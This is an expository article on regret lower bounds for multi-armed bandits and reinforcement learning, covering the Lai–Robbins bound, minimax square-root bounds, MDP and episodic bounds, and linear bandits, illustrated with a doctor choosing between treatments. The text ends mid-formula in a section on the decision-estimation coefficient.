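# Regret lower bounds and the unavoidable cost of exploration

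## What regret measures and why learning by acting costs reward

Regret lower bounds are theorems in statistics and machine learning about agents that have to learn by acting. Such an agent does not know at the start which actions are good and finds out by trying them, so some of the actions it takes will be poor. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the best action from the beginning. A lower bound is a proof that no strategy can reduce this loss below a certain amount. The theorems bear on whether anyone who acts in an unknown world must lose reward through trial and error, or whether enough intelligence could avoid this loss.

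### The bandit problem

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing which slot machine ("one-armed bandit") to play next. *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) describes it through a doctor who has several treatments for one condition and does not know how well any of them works. She gives each patient one treatment and sees whether the patient recovers before the next one arrives. Suppose there are two treatments, A, which cures 60% of patients, and B, which cures 50%, and the doctor wants to cure as many people as she can. Each treatment is an arm, one of the K actions open to the agent, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. Here K is 2, and the reward is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise.

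The problem is hard because the doctor never learns what the other treatment would have done for the patient she has just treated. If she gives everyone A, she will learn A's cure rate very precisely and nothing about B's. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrasts a news site, which learns only whether a reader clicked on the headline it showed, with an investor, who can look up how every stock did, including the ones she did not buy. A shop is somewhere in between, since a customer who pays $5 would also have paid $4. The investor also makes mistakes while she has little data, but she has no reason to buy a poor-looking stock just to learn about it. The doctor does have a reason to prescribe a poor-looking treatment, because its results in the first few patients may have been poor by chance. Exploration is trying an action to gain information, and exploitation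 is taking the action that looks best so far. When the agent sees only the reward of the action it chose, more of one usually means less of the other.

The gap of an arm is the difference in mean reward between the best arm and that arm, so B has a gap of 0.1. The horizon, T, is the number of steps that count. Regret is the expected reward of always acting optimally minus the expected reward the agent gets, summed over those T steps. Since each pull of an arm costs that arm's gap on average, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, also write regret as a sum over arms:

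R(T) = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)]

Here Δₐ is the gap of arm a, and E[Nₐ(T)] is the expected number of times the agent pulls it. If the doctor treats 1,000 patients and on average gives B to 150 of them, her regret is 0.1 × 150 = 15 cures. Giving A adds no regret, even when the patient isn't cured. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this quantity pseudo-regret, to distinguish it from a stricter measure that compares the agent with whichever arm did best on the actual draws. Chance alone can move the stricter measure by about √T, which would hide much of the difference between good and bad strategies.

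Thompson began the study of the problem in 1933, with medical trials in mind. Robbins gave it its modern form in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), and a National Academy of Sciences memoir of him (2024) counts it among the research areas he created. He imagined two coins of unknown bias that pay a dollar for each head, and asked how much a player loses per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs". A player who keeps the same coin after heads and switches after tails loses at most 17.2 cents per toss in the long run, compared with up to 50 cents for one who picks a coin at random and sticks to it. Robbins also described a rule that follows the coin with the better average so far but returns to each coin on a fixed schedule, less and less often. The loss per toss then shrinks to zero, though the total loss can still grow without limit, more slowly than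 the number of tosses.

In a bandit, the doctor's prescription today doesn't affect which patient arrives tomorrow. In many real problems, actions do affect later situations, and the standard model for these is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, and each action brings a reward and changes the state with fixed probabilities. If the environment resets after a set number of steps, each stretch between resets is called an episode, and its length is the horizon, H. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, and even there, learning requires giving up some reward.

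### Explore-then-commit

The doctor's most obvious plan is to run a trial in which she gives each treatment to n patients, then give the treatment with the higher cure rate to everybody else. This strategy is called explore-then-commit. The trial loses 0.1 × n cures on average, because n patients get B. B may also do better in the trial by luck, in which case the remaining 1,000 − 2n patients all get B as well. The losses below use the normal approximation for the chance of this happening.

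| Patients per treatment in the trial | Chance of committing to B | Cures lost in the trial | Cures lost afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 | 31.9 | 32.9 |
| 50 | 16% | 5 | 14.1 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 7.7% | 10 | 6.1 | 16.1 |
| 200 | 2.2% | 20 | 1.3 | 21.3 |
| 400 | 0.2% | 40 | under 0.1 | 40.0 |

After ten patients per treatment, the doctor chooses the wrong one a third of the time. After 400 per treatment, she is almost certain to be right, but only 200 patients are left to benefit. The best trial has about 100 patients per treatment and loses 16 cures, compared with 50 for a doctor who picks a treatment at random and ignores the results. Robbins described the same dilemma in choosing the size of a preliminary sample and thought it typical of sequential experiments.

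But the figure of 100 depends on the gap, which the doctor does not know. If A cured 80% of patients, about 25 per treatment would be right, and she would lose about 10 cures. With 100 per treatment, she would lose 30. Slivkins shows that if she has to fix n in advance without knowing the gap, the best regret she can guarantee grows as T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

She could instead alternate the treatments, watch the results as they come in, and stop once the difference looks clear. That helps, but Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) proved in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* that it is still not optimal. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates their bounds for two arms whose rewards have normal noise of variance 1. An explore-then-commit agent that does not know the gap has regret of at least about (4/gap) × ln T over a long horizon.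 The best strategies that never commit for good have half that regret. If the agent knows the gap, the explore-then-commit bound falls to (1/gap) × ln T, but no further, because the agent still does not know which arm is better.

### How much one observation is worth

The length of a sensible trial depends on how much the doctor learns from each patient. The KL divergence measures this. It is the average evidence, in natural-log units, that one observation gives for the true distribution over another. For an arm that pays 1 with true probability p, set against a rival hypothesis that the probability is q, the formula is

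kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose B cures 50% of patients and the doctor wonders whether it cures 60%. Each failure is evidence for 50%, with weight ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223, and each cure is evidence for 60%, with weight ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182. Cures and failures are equally common, so the net evidence for 50% averages only 0.020 per patient. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0, so she needs roughly 150 patients on B to expect that much evidence. If the rival hypothesis were a cure rate of 90%, the average would be 0.51 and six patients would be enough. For small differences, the evidence per patient shrinks with the square of the difference, so telling 50% from 55% takes about 600 patients.

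### Two worlds that look the same

None of this rules out a better strategy than explore-then-commit. There are infinitely many strategies, so they can't be checked one by one. Most proofs of lower bounds instead use two environments that the agent cannot yet tell apart and that require different actions.

Suppose the doctor already knows that A cures 60% of patients. B might be weak and cure 50%, or strong and cure 70%. If she gives everyone A, she sees the same results whether B is weak or strong. She loses nothing if B is weak, but one cure in every ten patients if B is strong. To find out which it is, she has to prescribe B, and if B is weak, she loses a tenth of a cure per patient on average. The KL divergence between cure rates of 50% and 70% is 0.087, so she would need about 34 patients on B to expect odds of 20 to 1 that it is weak, losing 3.4 cures in the process. Better reasoning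 cannot replace these trials, because only prescribing B produces data that distinguish the two cases.

Slivkins gives a short, complete proof of this type. A coin is either fair or lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2, and someone must say which after T flips, with a 99% chance of being right in either case. Any decision rule amounts to a list of the flip sequences for which it answers "biased". KL divergence adds up over independent flips, so by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any such list differs between the two coins by at most ε√T. A rule that is right 99% of the time needs a difference of at least 0.98, so T must exceed 1/(4ε²), which is 625 flips for a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. This bound holds for every list, so the proof, as Slivkins remarks, "applies to all decision rules at once".

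This implies regret only if the two worlds have no best action in common. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* that if both worlds share a best arm, an agent can pull it forever and have no regret in either, without learning which world it is in. When more than half of the arms are optimal, any two worlds share an optimal arm, so an argument from a single pair fails. Ji and colleagues instead compared a larger collection of worlds and found that the unavoidable regret then shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of suboptimal arms, but does not vanish while any are left.

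Such a proof can use only worlds in the model class, the set of environments that the agent has not ruled out before it starts. (Robbins already assumed that the two populations are "known only to belong to some class D".) If the doctor knew for certain beforehand that B cures no more than 55%, she could rule out a strong B and give everyone A with no trial and no regret. So a lower bound covers every strategy, but only for a given model class. An agent can beat it with knowledge that shrinks the class, but not by processing the same data better. How much such knowledge can help is a much harder question than the theorem itself.

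### What the bounds measure

An instance-dependent bound applies to regret in one particular environment, such as this doctor with these two cure rates. No positive bound can hold for every strategy, because a doctor who always prescribes A has zero regret wherever A is best. Researchers therefore consider only strategies that do well across the whole model class. Kaufmann and Garivier require regret to grow more slowly than any power of T in every environment of the class, and for such strategies the least possible regret grows with the logarithm of T.

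A worst-case, or minimax, bound concerns regret in the hardest environment of the model class, and it also holds for prejudiced doctors. It grows with √T, but a strategy may still do far better in most other environments. Robbins was asking for this quantity in 1952 when he wrote that it would be interesting to know the smallest worst-case loss any rule can achieve in n tosses.

Both bounds measure something different from the number of samples needed to identify the best action, a problem called best-arm identification. A company comparing two versions of its website may accept lost sales for a week if it then knows which version to keep. Best-arm identification counts every trial equally, while regret counts only trials of the worse arm. The doctor's trial with 100 patients per treatment uses 200 samples, but its regret is 10 cures. The number of samples needed grows as 1/gap², while the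 regret from collecting them grows only as 1/gap, because each sample of the worse arm adds one gap to the regret. Two nearly equal treatments therefore take a very long time to tell apart, but the choice between them hardly matters to each patient. To keep regret low, the doctor never has to declare a winner and can stay slightly unsure forever, provided that she prescribes B less and less often.

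## The logarithmic lower bound of Lai and Robbins

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how often the doctor must go on prescribing the worse treatment, 33 years after Robbins had posed the problem. Over a long horizon T, any strategy that does well across the whole model class must pull each worse arm a at least about this many times:

E[Nₐ(T)] ≥ ln T / KL(a, best)

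Here KL(a, best) is the KL divergence from arm a's reward distribution to the best arm's, so an arm that closely resembles the best one needs more pulls. Each pull costs the arm's gap, which gives a bound on regret:

R(T) ≥ Σₐ (Δₐ / KL(a, best)) · ln T

The theorem is asymptotic. For any number smaller than 1/KL(a, best), the ratio of E[Nₐ(T)] to ln T stays above that number once T is large enough. Lai and Robbins also proved that the chance of pulling arm a fewer than, say, 99% of ln(T)/KL(a, best) times shrinks to zero as T grows.

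### The condition

The theorem covers only strategies whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T in every environment of the class. Growth like √T or even T^0.01 is too fast, while any multiple of ln T is slow enough. Researchers now call such strategies consistent. (Lai and Robbins used the word for a weaker property, that the average reward per pull approaches the best arm's mean.)

This rules out the doctor who always prescribes A, because although she has no regret if A is best, her regret grows in proportion to T if B is better.

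The condition also excludes the doctor who tries each treatment on 100 patients and then commits. Her 7.7% chance of committing to B means an average loss of about 6 cures with 1,000 patients, but about 7,700 with a million. Returning to each treatment on a schedule fixed in advance, as Robbins proposed in 1952, doesn't solve the problem either. Lai and Robbins pointed out that the right schedule depends on the unknown cure rates, so the data have to determine when to try B again.

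### The bound for two treatments

When A cures 60% of patients and B cures 50%, the divergence is kl(0.5, 0.6) = 0.0204, so a doctor with a consistent strategy must give B to at least about 49 × ln T of the T patients. For a million patients, ln T is 13.8, so about 677 patients get B and the regret is 68 cures. For a billion patients, the regret is 102 cures. Every tenfold increase in T adds another 113 patients on B and 11 lost cures. Around the millionth patient, only about one patient in 20,000 gets B.

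If B cured 55%, the doctor would have to prescribe it to about 194 × ln T patients, or 2,685 out of a million. That is four times as many patients, but each loses only half as much chance of a cure, so her regret doubles to 134 cures.

The evidence from 677 patients is 677 × 0.0204 = 13.8, which corresponds to odds of a million to one. In general, the doctor needs enough evidence to give odds of about T to 1 against B being the better treatment. She has to be surer when she will treat more patients, because a wrong conclusion would give more of them the worse treatment.

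### The proof

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, derive the theorem in a few lines from one inequality. Take any two worlds with the same arms but different reward distributions, and let Z be any number between 0 and 1 that someone could compute from the record of pulls and rewards. Then

Σₐ E[Nₐ(T)] · KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) ≥ kl(E[Z], E′[Z])

where νₐ and ν′ₐ are arm a's distributions in the real world and in the alternative one, and E and E′ are averages over what happens in each.

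The left side is the average evidence in the full record for the real world over the alternative. Each pull of arm a adds KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) on average. The agent's choices add nothing, because the strategy makes the same choice after the same record in either world. The right side is the evidence in Z alone, which cannot exceed the evidence in the full record because Z is a summary of it. So a strategy can behave very differently in two worlds only if it has pulled the arms whose reward distributions differ between them.

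For the alternative, we leave A at 60% and raise B from 50% to slightly more than 60%, so that B becomes the better treatment. This is a confusing alternative, a world in the model class that looks the same as the real one as long as the doctor prescribes A, but in which she should prescribe B. Only B has changed, so the left side is E[N_B(T)] times a number slightly larger than kl(0.5, 0.6).

For Z, take the share of patients who get B. A consistent strategy gives B to almost nobody in the real world and to almost everybody in the alternative. Write p and q for the two average shares. A short calculation shows that

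kl(p, q) ≥ (1 − p) · ln(1/(1 − q)) − ln 2

In the real world, p tends to 0. In the alternative, 1 − q is the share of patients who get A, which is now the worse treatment. By the consistency condition, for every α > 0, fewer than T^α patients get A once T is large enough. Their share is then below T^α/T, so ln(1/(1 − q)) is at least (1 − α) · ln T, and the right side of the inequality grows like ln T. We get the theorem by dividing by the divergence and letting α and the extra cure rate given to B shrink to zero.

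Lai and Robbins compared the same two worlds using a change of measure, which recomputes the probability of a record under a different world. In the alternative world, a consistent strategy gives B to nearly everyone, so records with few prescriptions of B have a probability of only about 1 in T. With so few prescriptions of B, a record can't be T times as likely in the real world as in the alternative, so such records must also be rare in the real world.

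Bubeck's lecture notes *Bandit theory, part I* reach the logarithm by weighing two costs against each other. Suppose that one arm pays 1 half of the time and that the other is either better or worse by Δ. After t pulls of the uncertain arm, the chance of guessing wrongly is still at least about exp(−tΔ²). The regret in the two cases together is then at least about

Δ · (t + T · exp(−tΔ²))

The first term is the regret from testing, and the second is the regret from being wrong for the rest of the run. The best choice of t is ln(TΔ²)/Δ², which makes the total about ln(TΔ²)/Δ. Each extra pull reduces the risk of error by the same factor, so a horizon ten times as long needs only a fixed number of extra pulls.

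### Other rewards and larger worlds

Lai and Robbins assumed that a single unknown number, such as a cure rate, determines each arm's distribution. Many reward distributions take more than one number to describe. A film's ratings, for example, can be any mixture of one to five stars. Burnetas and Katehakis (1996), in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Sequential Allocation Problems*, extended the bound to distributions with several unknown parameters. Their version replaces KL(a, best) with K_inf, the smallest divergence from arm a's distribution to any distribution in the class with a mean above the best arm's. The number of pulls arm a needs therefore depends on which of these distributions is hardest to distinguish from its own.

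Later proofs removed most of the remaining assumptions. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) gives a short proof for problems with a single best arm. The proof by Garivier and colleagues does not require a single best arm or any condition on the class.

A larger class contains more alternatives, so K_inf is the same or smaller and the bound is the same or higher. If the class contains no distribution with a mean above the best arm's, K_inf is infinite and the bound is zero, as for the doctor who knows beforehand that B cures no more than 55% of patients. In some structured classes, where pulling one arm gives information about others, regret need not grow logarithmically even though the agent starts out uncertain.

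A logarithmic bound also holds in many MDPs, with visits to state-action pairs in place of pulls. Burnetas and Katehakis proved this in 1997 for environments in which every fixed policy keeps returning to every state. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other with the right actions. In these environments, the agent has to travel to the states where it needs to test actions, and the constant in front of ln T is computationally hard to determine even when the environment is known. Neither result covers environments with a state that the agent can never leave.

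### Strategies that reach the bound

Some strategies have regret that approaches this lower bound as T grows, so the bound is asymptotically tight. Lai and Robbins gave the first such strategies. Their rule keeps track of a leader, the arm with the highest average reward among those pulled often enough. It considers the arms in turn and pulls one only if an optimistic estimate of its mean is at least the leader's average.

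KL-UCB, analysed in *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012), is a simpler rule. For each arm it computes the highest mean that the data have not yet ruled out at odds of about t to 1, where t is the total number of pulls so far, and it pulls the arm with the highest such value. If B had cured 50 out of 100 patients after a million patients overall, the highest cure rate still plausible for B would be about 75%, and the doctor would try it again. If B had cured half of 677 patients, the figure would be 60%, the same as A's true rate. KL-UCB therefore largely stops pulling B after about the number of pulls that the theorem requires.

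An older family of rules uses only the gap Δ, not the KL divergence. For rewards of 0 or 1, Kaufmann and Garivier give the leading term of these rules' regret as 1/(2Δ) × ln T per worse arm. With cure rates of 60% and 50%, the constant multiplying ln T is 5.0, close to the theorem's 4.9. With success rates of 5% and 4%, the constant is 50 and the theorem's is 8.9, because rare successes make each arm's results much less noisy than the older rules allow for.

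The IMED strategy also reaches the bound. For each arm, it adds the evidence that the arm is worse than the current leader to the logarithm of the number of times it has pulled that arm, then pulls the arm with the lowest total. *A Note on KL-UCB+ Policy for the Stochastic Bandit* (2019) points out that IMED needs little computation, and *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) notes that the analysis of IMED covers all bounded rewards. *An Asymptotically Optimal Policy for Uniform Bandits* (2015) studies rewards distributed uniformly over an unknown range.

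Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one value at random from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. According to Kaufmann and Garivier, researchers proved only in the 2010s that it reaches the bound for arms with rewards of 0 or 1, given a suitable starting distribution.

An agent can reach the bound and still have very high regret in rare runs. If it gathers evidence only until the odds are T to 1, it still has a chance of roughly 1 in T of settling on the wrong arm, and in that run it loses the gap at nearly every step. Because such runs are so rare, they add only about one gap to the average regret. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) describes judging strategies by expected regret alone as fundamentally limited, and also studies the tail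 of the regret distribution.

### The three phases of regret

Measured regret usually grows linearly at first, whereas a logarithm is steepest at the start and then flattens. Garivier and colleagues proved that this initial linear growth is unavoidable for any strategy that gives the best arm at least an equal share of the pulls, T/K, in every environment. As long as T is at most 1/(8 · K_inf) for some worse arm, such a strategy must pull that arm at least T/(2K) times, which is half of an equal share.

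The proof uses the same inequality as before. In an alternative world where the worse arm is the best one, the strategy must pull it in nearly all rounds. Until the agent has enough evidence to distinguish the two worlds, it cannot pull that arm much less often in the real one.

For two arms with success rates of 50% and 49%, this linear phase lasts for at least 625 pulls. It lasts longer with more arms, because each arm gets fewer of the pulls. For seven arms with rates between 4.3% and 5%, the bound for the worst arm guarantees a linear phase of 231 pulls, while a bound on all the suboptimal arms together guarantees one of 1,619. When Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling, the linear phase seemed to last longer than the bound for a single arm guarantees.

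In the transition phase that follows, the differences between the arms begin to show. By the final, logarithmic phase, the agent has already identified the best arm with high confidence, and its occasional pulls of the others only confirm this. Garivier and colleagues warn that this phase "may often be out of reach in applications", especially when there are many arms.

They illustrated this with six arms that have success rates of 5%, 4%, 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%, running Thompson sampling 500 times and averaging the results. The regret rose almost linearly at first and stayed far below the Lai–Robbins formula at every horizon in the experiment. For these arms the formula is about 16.3 × ln T, and the 4% arm alone accounts for more than half of it. After 1,000 pulls the formula gives a regret of 112, although an agent that pulled the worst arm every time would have a regret of only 45. Even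 an agent that picks arms at random stays below the formula for about the first 5,000 pulls.

### Reading the theorem as a practical limit

The theorem describes how regret must eventually grow. It does not give a minimum for regret at a particular horizon, though people often read the formula that way, a reading Kaufmann and Garivier call a "wrong folk theorem". The theorem's proof becomes informative only when T is so large that any reasonable strategy has almost certainly found the best arm.

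For the doctor with 1,000 patients, the formula gives a regret of 34 cures. A simple trial followed by a commitment to one treatment loses fewer than 34, whether the trial gives each treatment to 10, 50, 100 or 200 patients. Bubeck's argument helps explain the difference because it has ln(TΔ²) where the formula has ln T. With a gap Δ of 0.1 and 1,000 patients, ln(TΔ²) is 2.3 and ln T is 6.9. At this gap the two differ by 4.6 for every T, and that difference is less than a tenth of ln T only when T exceeds 10²⁰.

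Garivier and colleagues also proved a version for finite horizons, in which the required number of pulls is lower than ln T / K_inf by a term of order ln(ln T). But with the constants from their proof, this version requires no pulls until the doctor has treated more than ten trillion patients. Applying their basic inequality directly works better. With a million patients, if her strategy pulls the worse arm about ln T / KL times in whichever world she is in, the inequality implies that at least about 140 of the 677 prescriptions of B were necessary.

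Tests on real data show a similar shortfall. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* uses the ten most-rated films in a public set of movie ratings as arms, and a pull gives a reward of 1 if a randomly drawn rating is at least four stars. After 20,000 pulls, the regret of KL-UCB, Thompson sampling and IMED was between 53% and 81% of the Lai–Robbins formula. The regret of UCB1, an older rule that uses only the gap, was four times the formula's value. The basic inequality accounted for only 16% to 37% of the three better strategies' pulls of worse arms. The inequality compares only average pull counts and discards much of the evidence in the record, so the remaining pulls were not necessarily wasted.

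A second test in the same paper shows the effect of assuming the wrong class of distributions. The reward was the full star rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, but KL-UCB and Thompson sampling still treated it as a coin toss with the same mean. Their regret was 1.5 to 2.4 times the value given by the formula, while the regret of strategies that used the whole distribution of ratings stayed at 61% to 66% of that value.

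An agent with a fixed number of steps may also do better by giving up consistency. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, studied a rule that always pulls the arm with the highest score and never explores on purpose. The score is the arm's success rate after adding some imaginary results. If every arm starts with, for example, ten imaginary successes in ten trials, the rule drops an arm only after a long run of failures.

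This rule can still get stuck on a worse arm forever, so its expected regret is eventually proportional to T. Zhou and colleagues showed that adding more imaginary results makes the chance of getting stuck fall exponentially, but increases regret because the rule takes longer to abandon bad arms. The number can be chosen to balance these effects for a given horizon, and in their simulations the resulting rules matched or outperformed Thompson sampling and other leading strategies. A doctor who will treat 1,000 patients can accept a small risk of settling on B for good, but over an unlimited number of patients even a small risk eventually leads to more expected regret than continued testing.

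## Worst-case bounds and how they grow with the size of the world

The Lai–Robbins formula describes one environment over a very long run. A worst-case bound applies at every horizon T, because the hardest environment can change with T. For example, the best of ten arms may be better than the others by so little that an agent cannot find it in a million steps.

### The square-root bound

Garivier and colleagues give a compact version of a proof that Auer and colleagues published in 2002. It starts with K arms that each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Any strategy makes T pulls in total, so at least one arm gets no more than T/K of them on average. The proof then raises that arm's success rate to 1/2 + ε and leaves the others unchanged. That arm is now the best, and every pull of another arm adds ε to the expected regret.

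The agent can notice the difference only by pulling this arm. In the first world it does so at most T/K times, and each pull carries about 2ε² of evidence. If ε is a quarter of √(K/T), the total is only 1/8, which corresponds to odds of 1.13 to 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the arm's share of the pulls can then be at most about a quarter higher in the second world than in the first. There the agent still pulls wrong arms in at least 1 − 1/K − 1/4 of all steps, losing ε each time. So for every strategy, there is a world with rewards between 0 and 1 in which

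R(T) ≥ (1/20) · min{√(KT), T}

With ten arms and a million steps, √(KT) is 3,162 and the bound is 158. In this world the best arm gives a reward 50.08% of the time, and the others 50%. An agent would need to pull an arm about 2.4 million times to expect 20-to-1 odds in favor of such a difference, but an equal share of the steps is only 100,000 per arm. The factor of 1/20 is low because it also has to cover problems with two arms. For ten arms, the derivation above gives a regret of about 514, compared with 712 for an agent that picks arms at random. If there are more arms than steps, the bound is T/20, because the agent cannot try every arm once.

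Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a strategy called MOSS whose regret never exceeds a constant times √(KT), so the lower bound can be improved only by a constant factor.

### Why the square root and the logarithm agree

Regret that grows with √T seems to contradict regret that grows with ln T. Suppose nine arms each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, the tenth has a higher average reward by some gap, and the agent has a million steps.

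| Gap | Regret by the Lai–Robbins formula | Regret from picking arms at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 609 | 90,000 |
| 0.01 | 6,216 | 9,000 |
| 0.001 | 62,170 | 900 |

The agent finds the best arm early if the gap is 0.1 and adds little regret for most of the run, while a gap of 0.001 makes the run far too short for the formula to apply. Regret is highest between these extremes, where the gap is at the limit of what the agent can detect in the time available. This hardest gap is of order √(K/T), apart from logarithmic factors. If the run is 100 times as long, the hardest gap is ten times smaller and the worst-case regret ten times larger. In any single world, the gap stays the same as the run gets longer, so a good strategy eventually detects it and its regret then grows only logarithmically.

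MOSS has both a worst-case and a gap-dependent guarantee. Up to a constant factor, its regret is at most the smaller of √(KT) and (K/Δ) · ln(TΔ²/K), where Δ is the smallest gap.

### Many good arms

The hard world has one good arm among K. Ji and colleagues worked out how the bound changes if m arms are equally good, as may happen in writing code or solving a mathematical problem, where many answers are right. Apart from logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret is then

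(K − m)/√(Km) · √T

For 1,000 arms, this bound is 31.6√T if one arm is optimal, 2.8√T if 100 are, and 0.01√T if 990 are. The agent achieves this by ignoring most of the arms. With 100 optimal arms and a million steps, it draws 138 arms at random and runs an ordinary bandit strategy on them. The chance that the sample contains no optimal arm is less than one in two million.

But the agent has to know roughly how many good arms there are. Ji and colleagues proved that a strategy with near-optimal regret when 100 arms are good must have about ten times the optimal regret when only one is, again up to logarithmic factors. A large number of actions therefore doesn't in itself force high regret, provided the agent can count on many of them being good.

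### States, and the time it takes to get back

In an MDP, a poor action may also put the agent in a poor state. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the diameter, D. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average. The diameter is the longest of these average times. With S states and A actions in each, they proved that for every algorithm there is an MDP in which

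R(T) ≥ 0.015 · √(DSAT)

The theorem requires at least ten states and ten actions, a diameter of at least 20 · log_A S, and at least DSA steps. The transition probabilities stay fixed, and the diameter is finite, which rules out states the agent can never leave, so it can always recover from a mistake. With 100 states, ten actions, a diameter of 50 and a million steps, the lower bound on regret is about 3,350.

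The hard MDP consists of many copies of a simple pair of states, a good state with reward 1 per step and a poor state with reward 0. From the good state, every action moves the agent to the poor state with probability δ. From the poor state, every action moves it to the good state with probability δ, except that in one copy a single special action does so with probability δ + ε. The diameter of the pair is about 1/δ. A tree of zero-reward moves connects the copies, so the agent has on the order of SA candidates to test for the special action, which is why SA replaces the number of arms.

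The factor D arises because the actions rarely have a visible effect. Suppose δ is 1% and the special action succeeds 1.1% of the time. Using it whenever possible raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.524. To expect odds of 20 to 1 that an ordinary action is not the special one, the agent must try it about 63,000 times, because an action nearly always fails whether or not it is special. For a bandit arm with the same advantage in average reward, 2,600 pulls would be enough. The number of tries needed grows in proportion to D, and the regret grows in proportion to the square root of D.

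Researchers took years to establish that this bound is the right one. UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, guarantees regret of order DS√(AT), which in the example above is far more than the maximum possible regret of a million. Bartlett and Tewari had meanwhile published a lower bound with a quantity related to the diameter outside the square root. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that the standard proof techniques do not establish that lower bound, and conjectured that some algorithm achieves √(DSAT). *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) proved this up to logarithmic factors, although in the example above the guarantee applies only after more than 10⁷⁷ steps.

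The diameter D can also overstate the difficulty, because a world may have states that take a long time to reach but that the best policy never needs. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) cites a result by Boone and Zhang that replaces D with H*, the most total reward that an optimal agent can lose by starting in one state instead of another. H* is never larger than D and may be much smaller.

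### Episodes

If the environment resets after H steps, H replaces the diameter. In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) gave complete proofs of two bounds, in which T counts episodes instead of steps. The regret is at least of order √(H²SAT) if the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode, and at least of order √(H³SAT) if they may differ from step to step. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) had already sketched the second bound.

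In the hard environment for the second bound, the agent begins each episode in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then walks down a tree to one of many leaves and takes an action there, which leads to a good state with probability one half. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only from the latest possible arrival time onward, so the agent loses no reward by waiting. One action, at one leaf and at one moment, has a slightly higher chance of reaching the good state. The agent must therefore choose among roughly HSA combinations of moment, leaf and action, and success yields a reward proportional to H, so the bandit formula gives a regret of order H · √(HSAT). If the transitions don't depend on the step, the moment of leaving makes no difference and the factor of H inside the root disappears. The regret is then about √(SA/T) of the available reward, however long the episodes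 are.

This moderate dependence on H holds only when the tree is shallow compared with the episode's length. With a deeper tree, the bound becomes exponential in H.

Both bounds also assume that every episode follows the same rules. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary that chooses new transition probabilities for each episode, while the agent competes with the best fixed policy. The unavoidable regret is then of order √((SA)^H · T), with S states and A actions at each step, and an algorithm achieves this up to logarithmic factors. For two states, two actions and ten steps, (SA)^H is about a million, whereas H³SA is 4,000. With fixed transitions, whatever the agent learns about a state helps it on every path through that state. The adversary removes this advantage, so the agent has to evaluate entire histories, whose number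 grows exponentially with the length of the episode. An adversary increases regret far less in a bandit. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that even if an adversary sets every reward, a randomized strategy has a regret of at most √(2KT ln K) against the best fixed arm.

### Actions that share structure

The bounds so far treat every action as a separate unknown. Suppose a doctor can combine 20 drugs, giving or withholding each one. There are about a million combinations, so she would need about a million patients to try each one once. But if the effects of the drugs add up, she has only 20 numbers to learn. This is a linear bandit, in which each action has d known features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights.

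Cesa-Bianchi and Kakade (2011), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Linear Bandits*, gave an algorithm with regret of order √(dT ln N) for N actions and, up to logarithmic factors, d√T for infinitely many. For the doctor, √(dT ln N) is about 17,000, while √(KT) is about a million, the same as her number of patients. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) derives a similar bound for Thompson sampling that does not depend on the number of actions.

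The unavoidable regret still grows with the dimension d. *Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2026) presents a lower-bound proof by Lattimore and Szepesvári in which the agent chooses d numbers between −1 and 1, and each unknown weight is either 1/√T or −1/√T. Over T steps, one weight can contribute about √T to the total reward, but the noise in that total is also about √T, so the agent cannot reliably tell whether the weight is positive or negative. Choosing the wrong sign at every step would add 2√T to the regret. With d such weights, the unavoidable regret is of order d√T, about the same as for an ordinary bandit with d² arms.

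All of this holds only if the linear model is true. If some drugs interact, the best combination may not be the one with the highest sum of separate effects, and the bound for 20 unknowns no longer applies.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Bandits, MDPs and linear bandits each needed a hard environment of their own. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, defined a single quantity for all of them, the decision-estimation coefficient. It measures the best available tradeoff between regret now and information gained:

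dec(γ) = min over p, max over M of E[regret of π in M − γ · D²(M(π), M̄(π))]

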